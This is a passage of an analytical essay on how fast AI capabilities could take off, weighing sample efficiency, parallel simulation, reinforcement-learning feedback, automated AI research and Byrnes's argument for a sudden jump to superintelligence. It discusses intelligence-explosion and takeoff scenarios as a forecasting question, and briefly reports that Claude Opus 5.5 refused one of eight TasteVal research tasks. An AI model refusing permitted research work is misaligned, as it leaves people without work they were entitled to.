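In his reply, Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he thought the question was whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which are superhuman at particular jobs. He thought broad abilities require complicated combinations of many such tools, and that at past rates of progress human-level AI might be centuries away.

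That estimate has held up poorly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reread Yudkowsky's post a few years later and commented that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power and beat many specialised programs. Hanson had a stronger case for doubting that learning speed at Go is a good guide to learning speed elsewhere. Go has exact rules that a computer can apply in microseconds, and a finished game has an undisputed winner. Three days could replace centuries only because Go has these two features, and the argument Yudkowsky expected from sceptics is about tasks that lack them.

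### The case for calendar time

The view that calendar time matters more for takeoff depends on the claims that society reacts in calendar time, that developers can produce experience in parallel, and that every copy of a system benefits from a single training run.

Society reacts in calendar time. Regulators, rival companies and safety researchers get the same 72 hours whether a program plays ten games or ten million. But they can have much more warning than the length of the training run. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, but the project's first published program had beaten the European champion in October 2015, so anyone following the work had two years' notice. OpenAI Five took ten months to develop, although Rerun later reached a higher level in two months. A short run is most worrying when outsiders can't see the work that leads up to it, or when a developer can apply a known method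 to a new task and skip the years of preparation.

Producing experience in parallel works well, with losses. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes those losses with a quantity called the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the lessons from individual pieces of experience disagree. If they disagree a lot, an update has to average over many of them before it points in a useful direction. The number of updates a network needs follows roughly this rule:

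**updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + noise scale / batch size)**

While batches are much smaller than the noise scale, doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of updates needed, so twice the hardware finishes training in about half the time. Once batches are much larger than the noise scale, doubling them barely reduces the number of updates. The paper reports a noise scale of at least 10 million for five-against-five Dota 2, higher than for the one-against-one game, and tentatively attributes the difference to the greater variety of situations. Harder tasks can therefore benefit from more parallel practice than easy ones.

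The rule predicted too large a speed-up for OpenAI Five's early training. With a noise scale of 10 million, the eight times larger batch that Berner and colleagues tested should have made learning about seven times faster, but it was only 2.5 times faster. They had hoped for a speed-up proportional to the hardware and speculated that it would come closer to that later in training, when the problem gets harder. They expected their method to work on any two-team contest that a developer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. Whether a task can be simulated at that scale matters more than exactly how much of the speed-up is lost.

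Companies accept models that learn slowly because one training run serves every copy. Patel imagines a person who could become a competent programmer only after reading every public repository on GitHub. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who would be old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. A model that needs as much reading is a good investment, because its developer trains it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Divided among a billion sessions, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice would come to about 24 minutes each.

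Spreading the cost of training over many copies makes it affordable but no faster, since the first copy becomes useful only when the run ends. What happens after training matters more for takeoff, because a skill that one model has learned is available in every copy on the same day, whereas a thousand people who want to become surgeons each need their own years of training.

Patel also thinks this spreading works only for tasks common enough for a developer to prepare for in advance, while many jobs, including software engineering, involve problems that nobody prepared for. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. On unforeseen problems, each copy has to learn during use, and the other copies benefit only if the developer moves the lesson into the shared parameters, as Gou and colleagues did.

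### When practice runs in real time

Parallel practice does most of the work in this argument, so it helps to see what happens when each machine can practise only at normal speed. At 250 years a day, OpenAI Five's simulators got through 45,000 years in 180 days. A robot that learns by handling objects gets only one year per year. Rearranging the formula for years of experience gives the time needed:

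**calendar time = experience needed / (number of machines × speed-up)**

With a speed-up of 1, only the number of machines and the amount of experience are left:

| Machines practising in real time | 45,000 years needed | 450 years needed | 20,000 hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 years | 450 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 45 years | 5 months | 20 hours |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 1.6 days | 12 minutes |

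A thousand machines would need 45 years to gather this much experience. A hundred thousand would need about five months, roughly what OpenAI Five took, and just over 91,000 would match its pace. A learner that needed a hundredth of the experience could do in five months with a thousand machines what the less efficient one does with a hundred thousand. In this setting, better sample efficiency and a bigger fleet are interchangeable, so the choice between them depends on price.

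If an AI needs far more experience than a human to learn a task, this slows takeoff only to the extent that the experience takes calendar time to collect. OpenAI's Dota 2 system needed at least 20,000 times as much experience as a human, but it collected that experience in a few months. With the same gap, a job that a machine can practise only in the real world would take decades to learn, unless the developer could build and run an enormous fleet of machines.

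The table overstates how fast large fleets learn, because it assumes that dividing practice among robots makes it no less effective. Its last cell is especially unrealistic. A hundred thousand robots could complete 20,000 hours of practice in 12 minutes, but none of them would have time to find out whether what it tried had worked and then try something else. Some learning has to happen in sequence, so the length of one trial sets a minimum time that adding robots can't reduce.

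### Tasks that nobody can simulate

Robots that do ordinary physical work are the clearest example of AI lacking experience. Patel writes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but the millions of hours of demonstrations that companies have collected have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended jobs by themselves.

Scientific research has a similar problem at the testing stage. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) observes that AI agents can now do most of the work around an experiment, from the first idea to the written paper, but hypotheses still need real tests. Laboratories where robots run the experiments shorten that step. A person usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth doing, and the paper aims to have an agent make that decision too.

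*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) studied how AI agents behave when experiments are slow and irreversible. Each agent ran a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. Each crop took 180 days, followed by two days of cleaning, so each compartment could be planted twice. For every crop, the agent chose six settings, such as day temperature and hours of artificial light, and after that could only let the crop finish or destroy it. The crop variety, building and prices differed from site to site, and the agent had to work out their effects from its own harvests. At the end, it recommended one set of settings, which the researchers scored by profit per square metre in weather the agent had not seen.

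Three cheap language models did this at 48 sites, and so did a conventional optimisation program:

| Method | Before any experiment | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grower's settings, no experiments | €29.34 | €29.34 |
| Optimisation program | €29.34 | €33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | €28.35 | €29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | €26.86 | €28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €25.36 | €28.02 |

After a year of experiments, the language models ended up about where a grower would have started. In at least 94% of their runs, they waited for all of the first four crops to finish before planting again, so measurements taken during the season couldn't affect the next planting. The optimisation program staggered its crops and used such measurements, but it gained nothing from them.

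The result is weak evidence about what AI in general can do. The models were inexpensive, and one ran with its reasoning switched off. The optimisation program also had a head start, because it began from the grower's settings and Ding and Feng had tuned it on 788 earlier simulated crops, which would take about 390 years to grow one after another in a single compartment. The program's lead over the models also shrank when the researchers changed an assumption about how much heat passes through the walls.

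The time limit is the same whichever model is in charge. A better agent could learn more from each of the two rounds, and a bigger greenhouse would let it try more settings in each, but the year would still have only two rounds. A good simulator would allow more. The SlowLab study ran 480 campaigns in simulation that would have taken 480 years in one real greenhouse, and the model calls cost less than $20. But Ding and Feng have not calibrated the simulator to a real greenhouse, and it failed their outside check on temperature and humidity. An agent that practised in it for centuries of simulated time might learn methods that don't work in a real greenhouse.

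### How much a long task teaches

Even a task that runs entirely on computers can teach very little for the effort if the learner gets feedback only at the end. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked this out for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), measuring learning in bits of information.

In pretraining, each token brings a correction worth at most 16 bits, the information needed to pick it out of about 100,000. Ord puts the real figure at about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns one thing, whether it passed. If p is its chance of passing, the most that the verdict can tell it is:

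**bits per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

The pass/fail result of an attempt provides 1 bit of information on average when the chance of success is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when it is 99%, because success is nearly certain beforehand. Training a model to be very reliable therefore yields less information per attempt.

Ord divides the information a model gains from an attempt, at most one bit, by the attempt's length in tokens. Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, so they gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. For a task that takes a person an hour and a half, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, so it gains at most a millionth of a bit from each. That is around a million times less than in pretraining for the same amount of computation, and the ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. A developer can run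 many month-long attempts at once, so calendar time need not increase in proportion, but each attempt still uses a month's worth of computation to provide at most one bit.

Ord treats the figures as upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a careless comment on a discussion board, has little value, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. To explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well, he guesses that it deepens the skills developers choose to train but adds little breadth beyond them. If so, new models should surprise their developers with unplanned abilities less often than GPT-3 or GPT-4 did. The steep rise in scores on unfamiliar games during 2026 is some evidence against this, unless developers had been training on similar games.

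Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* uses benchmark results to show that OpenAI's reasoning models typically needed 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this are thin and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since those models. It agrees with Ord that more thinking is often the more efficient option, but only on tasks that the model can already solve by thinking longer. Further training can enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of thinking would solve.

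Reinforcement learning has done better than the bit count suggests. When Ord wrote, the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is a blog post by someone who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but then could not reconcile it with reinforcement learning's repeated successes.

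Part of the answer may be that developers can give a model more than one bit of feedback per attempt, as OpenAI Five's detailed reward already did in each game. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the inefficiency to the single-number reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself. It proposes showing the model written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, and having it reassess its attempt. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), Fu, Frans and colleagues reward a model for each stretch of a task in which it makes progress. In their analysis and their artificial test tasks, the advantage over a single final reward grows exponentially with the length of the task. On extremely hard mathematics problems, training made progress with these rewards but not with only a final reward.

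Fu and colleagues need one worked solution for every task to know what counts as progress. These are easy to get where people already have solutions. But their method doesn't help with unsolved problems, or with jobs such as running a company, where people disagree even afterwards about which steps were good. Ord's argument still mostly holds in these cases, and these jobs also tend to lack a simulator.

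### Letting automated research go first

AI companies plan to get round the shortage of experience by automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers invent a method that learns from as little experience as people do. The fullest defence of this plan is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips.

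The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained only on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can train networks for both games. The transformer, the standard architecture of language models, was designed for text but also handles images and sound. Human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. So if AI researchers working inside a data centre found a method that learned digital tasks from little data, it would probably learn physical ones from little data too. Companies could test this during development by checking the method on tasks very different from those used to develop it.

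Gathering the data would then be quick. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 working years of experience of that job. At 40 hours a week, that is around 80 years of continuous activity, or 33 careers of 20,000 hours. This would be plenty for a learner about as efficient as a person, but some 600 times too little for one that needed as much experience as OpenAI Five, which trained on at least 20,000 careers' worth of play. The better learning method therefore has to be found first.

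Forethought accepts that the need for data would slow the intelligence explosion, for two reasons. AI researchers will at first rely on the millions of pages that people have written about today's methods, but no such pages will exist for their new inventions, so models that need many examples will understand those inventions poorly. Data that is better than the best human work is also harder to make, because nobody can simply collect it. Forethought would be surprised if the two together made the explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that they would delay each step by a similar proportion, so the steps would still get shorter. It guesses that after the explosion, AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year, though some companies might refuse to share the records that give them their advantage.

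The twofold limit is a judgement, not a measurement, and covers only the explosion itself. Forethought grants that a lack of data might cause a significant delay before then, while AI is still reaching the level of human AI researchers. It is also unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever need as little data as a person does, and expects the efficiency to come from some mixture of in-context learning, synthetic data and new approaches. Patel asks whether systems that lack human sample efficiency can work out how to reach it, but leaves the answer for a later essay. Byrnes doubts that anyone has yet found the algorithms that would achieve it.

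### How well AI uses its experiments

AI research is more like Dota 2 than like growing plants in a greenhouse, because its experiments run on computers, many finish within hours, and a program can often score the result. But the experiments use scarce chips, so it matters that good researchers learn more from each one. This skill can be measured in much the same way as sample efficiency.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing the training text for a small language model. The contestant only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carried them out on one GPU, and each attempt ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours on the clock. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each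 task as the standard. The comparison fixes a score and asks who reached it with less:

**compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score**

The score is the final result of whichever of the two did worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically reached the experts' results in less than half the GPU time. It cost $282 an attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

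This is the nearest thing to direct evidence against the view that AI is always the slower learner. The experts and the model both had to economise on real experiments, and the model needed fewer GPU hours of them. Like the action count in ARC-AGI-3, this measure leaves out thinking, and the model could write unlimited tokens between experiments. That favours the model, but thinking more between experiments is also desirable when experiments are the expensive part. Researchers can also avoid running an experiment if they can predict its result. In a related test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them, and the best have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise in the results.

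Jaffe and Sherburn measured work done one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. A second chip would not have the same effect, because it adds experiments to each round, while a faster researcher completes more rounds. SlowLab's agents could run only two rounds of experiments a year. An AI researcher with a high multiplier learns more from each round, so this skill would help most where experiments are slow, but TasteVal did not test it there.

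The 2.3 multiplier is uncertain, and the data are consistent with values from 1.15 to 4.37. There were only eight tasks, results differed greatly between them, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one. All the tasks were small and came with a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts never had to work without the score. The quality of the final results has also improved more slowly than the multiplier, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

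An automated review of 540 TasteVal submissions from 18 models found no component that was not already in the literature, and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts did no better. 72% of their submissions combined known parts and the rest adapted or tuned them, so 40 GPU hours may be too little time for invention. But Forethought's plan requires inventing a more efficient way to learn, and neither the models nor the people showed they could do that here. TasteVal also supplies the problems, so it doesn't test the ability to choose a good one, which is a large part of research.

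Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of takeoff and call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better research judgement alone would make AI progress speed up without limit rises from 51% to 88%, and the middle estimate for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. The project has since shortened its own forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). In the other model, Cunningham and colleagues examine when software progress could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. With TasteVal's trend, it could do so across most of the range they consider plausible if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30%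 of the budget.

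## Whether the gap means better learning algorithms remain to be found

The takeoff models that Jaffe and Sherburn used assume that AI advances by refining methods it already has. Steven Byrnes expects a jump instead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for general intelligence, and that a far better kind, closer to how the brain learns, is waiting for someone to discover it. The experience gap looks like evidence for this view. The argument from the gap to a sudden takeoff has five steps:

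1. People learn from much less experience than machines, even in a fair comparison.
2. The reason is the way the brain learns, not what it already knows or how large it is.
3. A machine that learned this way would also need far less computation.
4. Researchers can find the method soon, and little work will remain once it starts to give impressive results.
5. AI could therefore go from unimpressive to far beyond people with almost no warning.

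Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could run human-level AI at human speed and train it from scratch. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive version and superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same stage takes millions of person-years. He expects the stage to last two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could cover all of it. If he is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and governments that watch only the largest data centres would miss most of them.

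### What is left after a fair comparison

Most of the well-known ratios of AI to human experience shrink when the two learners start with similar knowledge. Disguising the objects in a game slowed people at least tenfold. EMPA came close to people on most simple games, and GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3.

Some of the gap remains. Models that read as many words as a child hears still do worse than five-year-olds on unusual sentences, and AI companies still hire hundreds of experts to teach one skill to a model that has read more than any person could. The gap is widest when a lesson has to change the network's parameters and much narrower when the model can keep the lesson in its context. For a broad skill such as driving, the fairest test is Byrnes's proposal to give a general learning algorithm a virtual childhood before its 30 hours of lessons, but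 nobody has run it.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence that a better method exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a single learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats the same circuit about 100 million times. Its design has to fit in a small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet with that design people invented farming and rockets, which have no direct connection with life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the circuit do. According to Byrnes, a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that does everything the cortex does, but existing simulations are toys.

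This is strong evidence that there is a general, learnable method which nobody has yet written down. It is weaker evidence of how efficient that method is, because the cortex also has a very large number of connections, a body, and a childhood in which to learn.

The LessWrong essay that put AlphaStar's practice at 13,300 years argues that such advantages account for most of the gap. On this view, people learn quickly because they have prior knowledge, practise in imagination and have enormous brains. It attributes the rest of the gap to a few parts that AI still lacks, such as learned models of the world and better ways to keep learning after training, which researchers already have a rough idea of how to build.

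The essay's best example is Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. It first trained a simulator of the game on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside that simulator. It did much better than earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data. So a known technique can greatly reduce the experience an AI needs, at least in a game with plenty of recordings.

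The essay also considers whether the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections. Neural networks use backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through every layer to work out how each parameter should change, and the brain almost certainly does something else. But the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed suit slow, noisy cells that communicate only with their neighbours, and they don't beat backpropagation on GPUs. Researchers have also tried for over a decade to replace Adam, the standard procedure for turning errors into parameter updates, but companies still use it widely. This makes a far better update rule unlikely. A better overall design is still possible, and Byrnes expects the advantage to lie there.

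In his comments on the essay, Byrnes rejects the view of the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters, though he grants that it is coherent and would explain the brain's abilities and efficiency. He rejects it because brains, unlike language models, never stop learning, plan with a learned model, and don't learn by reproducing what other people say. His post gives the example of children who grow up without a grammatical language around them and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on text without any grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences.

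The example shows that children do more than imitate, but it isn't a fair test of the learning algorithm, because the children could talk to each other and a model in pretraining has no other learners to communicate with. A closer test would put many artificial agents in a world where they gain by communicating and see whether they develop grammar.

### How much data a bigger network saves

Brain size is the explanation that is easiest to check, because researchers have measured how a network's need for data changes as it grows. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses these measurements to argue that size can't close the gap. He relies on a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues:

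**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs, which gave exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, and adding training tokens shrinks only the last.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer who spends a fixed budget well therefore stops at the point where α times the parameter term equals β times the data term, which makes the parameter term 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82 times as large as the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started, and the amount of text can fall accordingly:

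**data saved = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times**

The same formula gives the saving for networks of finite size:

| Parameters, compared with the best use of the budget | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same | All of it | 1 unit |
| 10 times as many | About a quarter | 2.7 units |
| 30 times as many | A fifth | 6 units |
| 100 times as many | A sixth | 17 units |
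| Unlimited | Between an eighth and a ninth | Unlimited |

The brain's 150 trillion synapses are 30 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes for a frontier model. If a synapse counts as one parameter, a network as large as the brain would need about a fifth as much text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 54,000 times as many words as a person encounters by age 18, and even a network of unlimited size would need about 6,300 times as many. The exact constants matter little, since setting both exponents to 0.35 would reduce the text needed by at most about 7 times.

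Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve altogether doesn't follow quite so directly, because the formula uses a target that no child reaches. It estimates how much text a network needs to predict the next word as well as a frontier model does, and models have been better at this than people since about 2022. A child who has heard 200 million words couldn't match that loss. Part of the 54,000-fold difference therefore comes from learning obscure facts and the habits of millions of writers, and nobody has measured how much of the difference would remain if a model only had to reach a child's level of understanding.

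The formula also assumes that the network reads each token once. According to the LessWrong essay, repeating a text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. If the two savings multiplied, the total would be 34-fold, which would still leave most of the gap. The formula describes loss in pretraining, so it can't show how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new task. A larger network might need far fewer, as the essay's author believes.

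The calculation makes size a poor explanation for the amount of pretraining text. It does not rule out the other candidates, including a new algorithm, since a different way of learning would have a different curve.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes disagrees with his critics most sharply about computation. He told the essay's author that he thinks the brain is much more sample-efficient than current networks, but that his low estimate for computation comes mainly from how much computing the brain seems to do, rather than from the experience gap.

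*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that the brain's synapses carry 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. It treats 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need. An RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second.

A chip that merely kept pace with a brain would take as long as a person to grow up. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 3.8 × 10^8 seconds:

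**3.8 × 10^8 × 10^14 / (8.3 × 10^13) ≈ 4.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about 14 years**

Byrnes nevertheless expects training from birth to adult level to take perhaps two weeks, because it could run in parallel. At 10^14 operations a second, that would take about 380 of these GPUs, or about 40 at the low end of his range. To finish in two weeks on one GPU, the algorithm would have to process a childhood's worth of experience with far less computation than the brain uses. But 380 gaming GPUs would be a tiny cluster for an AI company, so his worry about small groups still applies.

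Other objections would raise the figure further. A commenter on the hardware post points out that the brain's signals are sparse and that GPUs run neural circuits in a very different way, so the same number of operations may not do the same amount of work. The brain may also need far more memory than a GPU has. At half a byte per synapse, 150 trillion synapses take up 75 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090. The memory objection depends on treating a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, which Byrnes doesn't accept.

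The essay's author expects gains in sample efficiency to require more computation, and thinks that training human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. EfficientZero fits this pattern, since it learned from two hours of play but needed seven hours on four GPUs. So does a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, in which a model learns to write one document from a related one and then generates new training text from the existing collection. The method recovered up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have given, but training the model and generating the documents took additional computation.

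Data and computation don't always trade off against each other. Before training a network on language, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on grid patterns, each made by a different simple computer rule that the network had to infer. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text did. This saved both data and computation, though the gain is small next to the thousandfold saving in compute that Byrnes has in mind.

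Many improvements also appear only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design that might save 10% of the compute in a small run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the next great improvement behaved like this, people experimenting on a gaming GPU would see little benefit and might drop the idea. Byrnes replies that this kind of evidence concerns language models, and that past curves are not evidence about a different kind of algorithm. That may be true, but then no system trained so far supports his one-GPU guess.

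### How soon someone could find it

One objection is that AI companies have spent billions and would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that lucrative technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He names exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

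Byrnes also expects language models to help with the search for a new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. But GPT-5.6 Sol has solved open problems in mathematics, which no search engine or programming library does by itself.

Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, starts from the same gap and concludes that general AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to make machines learn as efficiently as people. The LessWrong essay at first called this nearly the opposite of Byrnes's conclusion, but its wording changed after Byrnes objected that the two views sounded compatible. Both think something fundamental is missing. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that general AI would probably take 5 to 25 years, though he put little weight on the guess.

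Bouchard and Byrnes disagree about how much warning there would be, and the gap can't settle that. Not knowing how to close the gap is a reason to think the discovery hasn't been made yet, but it doesn't show when it might be. Another commenter on the essay observed that a prototype could appear at any time and reach full scale within a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did in 2025. The essay's author objects to Bouchard's inference on different grounds, arguing that even if AI stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people, companies could still automate many jobs because running another copy of a trained model can cost much less than a salary.

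Past progress gives some idea of how fast ordinary research moves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over that period, better text made training 12 times more compute-efficient, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient.

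The recipes, which cover the network's design and how training adjusts it, are the part closest to a learning algorithm. Their efficiency doubled about every three years. At that pace, a 54,000-fold gap would take about 50 years to close, even if the whole gain had gone into using less text. This extrapolation is crude because the test used small models, so it would miss improvements that help only at large scale, and because it covered only public recipes. The test also tracked refinements to a familiar design, while Byrnes is talking about replacing the design.

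The past could be a poor guide if AI research is automated. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that AI progress in the first year after full automation would be worth about a million-fold increase in compute, an estimate it labels speculative. It uses the gain for more copies, faster thinking and better judgement, and doesn't say what would happen to the experience gap. A million-fold gain is larger than any of the gaps in pretraining text, but compute and experience aren't interchangeable. A developer could use all of the gain to train on more text and have a learner no more efficient than before. Like Forethought's plan, the estimate also depends on language models first becoming good enough to run the research, and Byrnes doubts that they will.

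### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published figures that might show learning is getting better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, their average loss per token before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

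*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase, which none of them had trained on. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since with the Chinchilla constants, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

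But the chart plots loss against release date, so the sevenfold figure measures speed over calendar time. Measuring sample efficiency would require comparing models trained on the same amount of text. Loss also falls when a company buys more chips, trains a larger network, or collects more text or text more similar to the test text. Only gains from a new kind of learning algorithm, rather than a refinement of existing ones, would support Byrnes's case.

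gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a plain explanation that involves no breakthrough. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model with the code name Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its stored-up improvements and use the chips it had accumulated in a few larger and larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

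OpenAI's figures fit this account. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered log-perplexity by about 0.08, which would take three and a half years at the slow rate of 0.022 a year. Almost all of the improvement between 2022 and early 2026 could therefore have come at the start, followed by a long stall. Over the whole period, log-perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of nearly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average, which is still fast but looks less like a sudden change in how machines learn.

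Loss has broken its trend, but two broad capability indexes have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note that tries to explain why. The note's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

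Loss also doesn't reflect what developers add after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki's and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among openly available reasoning models with the same loss, scores on one of those indexes, the Epoch Capabilities Index, still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress in these models came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

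Determining whether OpenAI's networks now learn more from each token would require knowing the parameter count, the amount and kind of training text, and the training compute for each of the 13 models. Without this information, delayed scaling plus accumulated refinements is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions.

### How sudden the jump would be

If someone does find a much better algorithm, Byrnes expects a sudden jump in ability even if AI doesn't improve itself, because such a system could not reach human level by copying human text. In his view, it would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and the hard part would be reaching human level at all. Once it could do that, a little more training would take it past people. He can't think of a bottleneck that would hold a system at roughly human level through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he challenges those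 who expect a gradual takeoff to name one.

The need to practice in real time may limit how much better algorithms can speed up learning. Byrnes describes a superintelligence as able to work out whatever it doesn't know, and imagines one spending a day reading about cryptocurrency and experimenting with the code. That is plausible for a subject made up of text and programs. A system learning from greenhouse crops would still have to wait for each harvest, though it might need far fewer of them.

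In the comments on his post, Byrnes and a commenter argued about whether any of this changes the speed of takeoff. Byrnes said that people who expect language models to learn to run a restaurant, for example, would collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant to train in, which no human owner has ever done. Gathering that material can be slow or expensive, and sometimes it doesn't exist. An AI that learned like a person would start running the restaurant and improve as it went. He added that "sample efficiency" is a misleading term for this, because people often do things that nobody has done before and so have no samples.

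The commenter agreed that the difference was real but expected it to matter little for takeoff speeds. People would also gain from preparing training material for their own difficult tasks, and would do so more often if thousands of copies could use what one person learned. A restaurant is probably easy enough that a general AI could manage without such preparation. As AI became more capable, it could match people without special preparation, but would still use it wherever the better performance justified it. The commenter also thought that sample efficiency still had a clear enough meaning, namely how well an AI learns from a given amount of data compared with a person.

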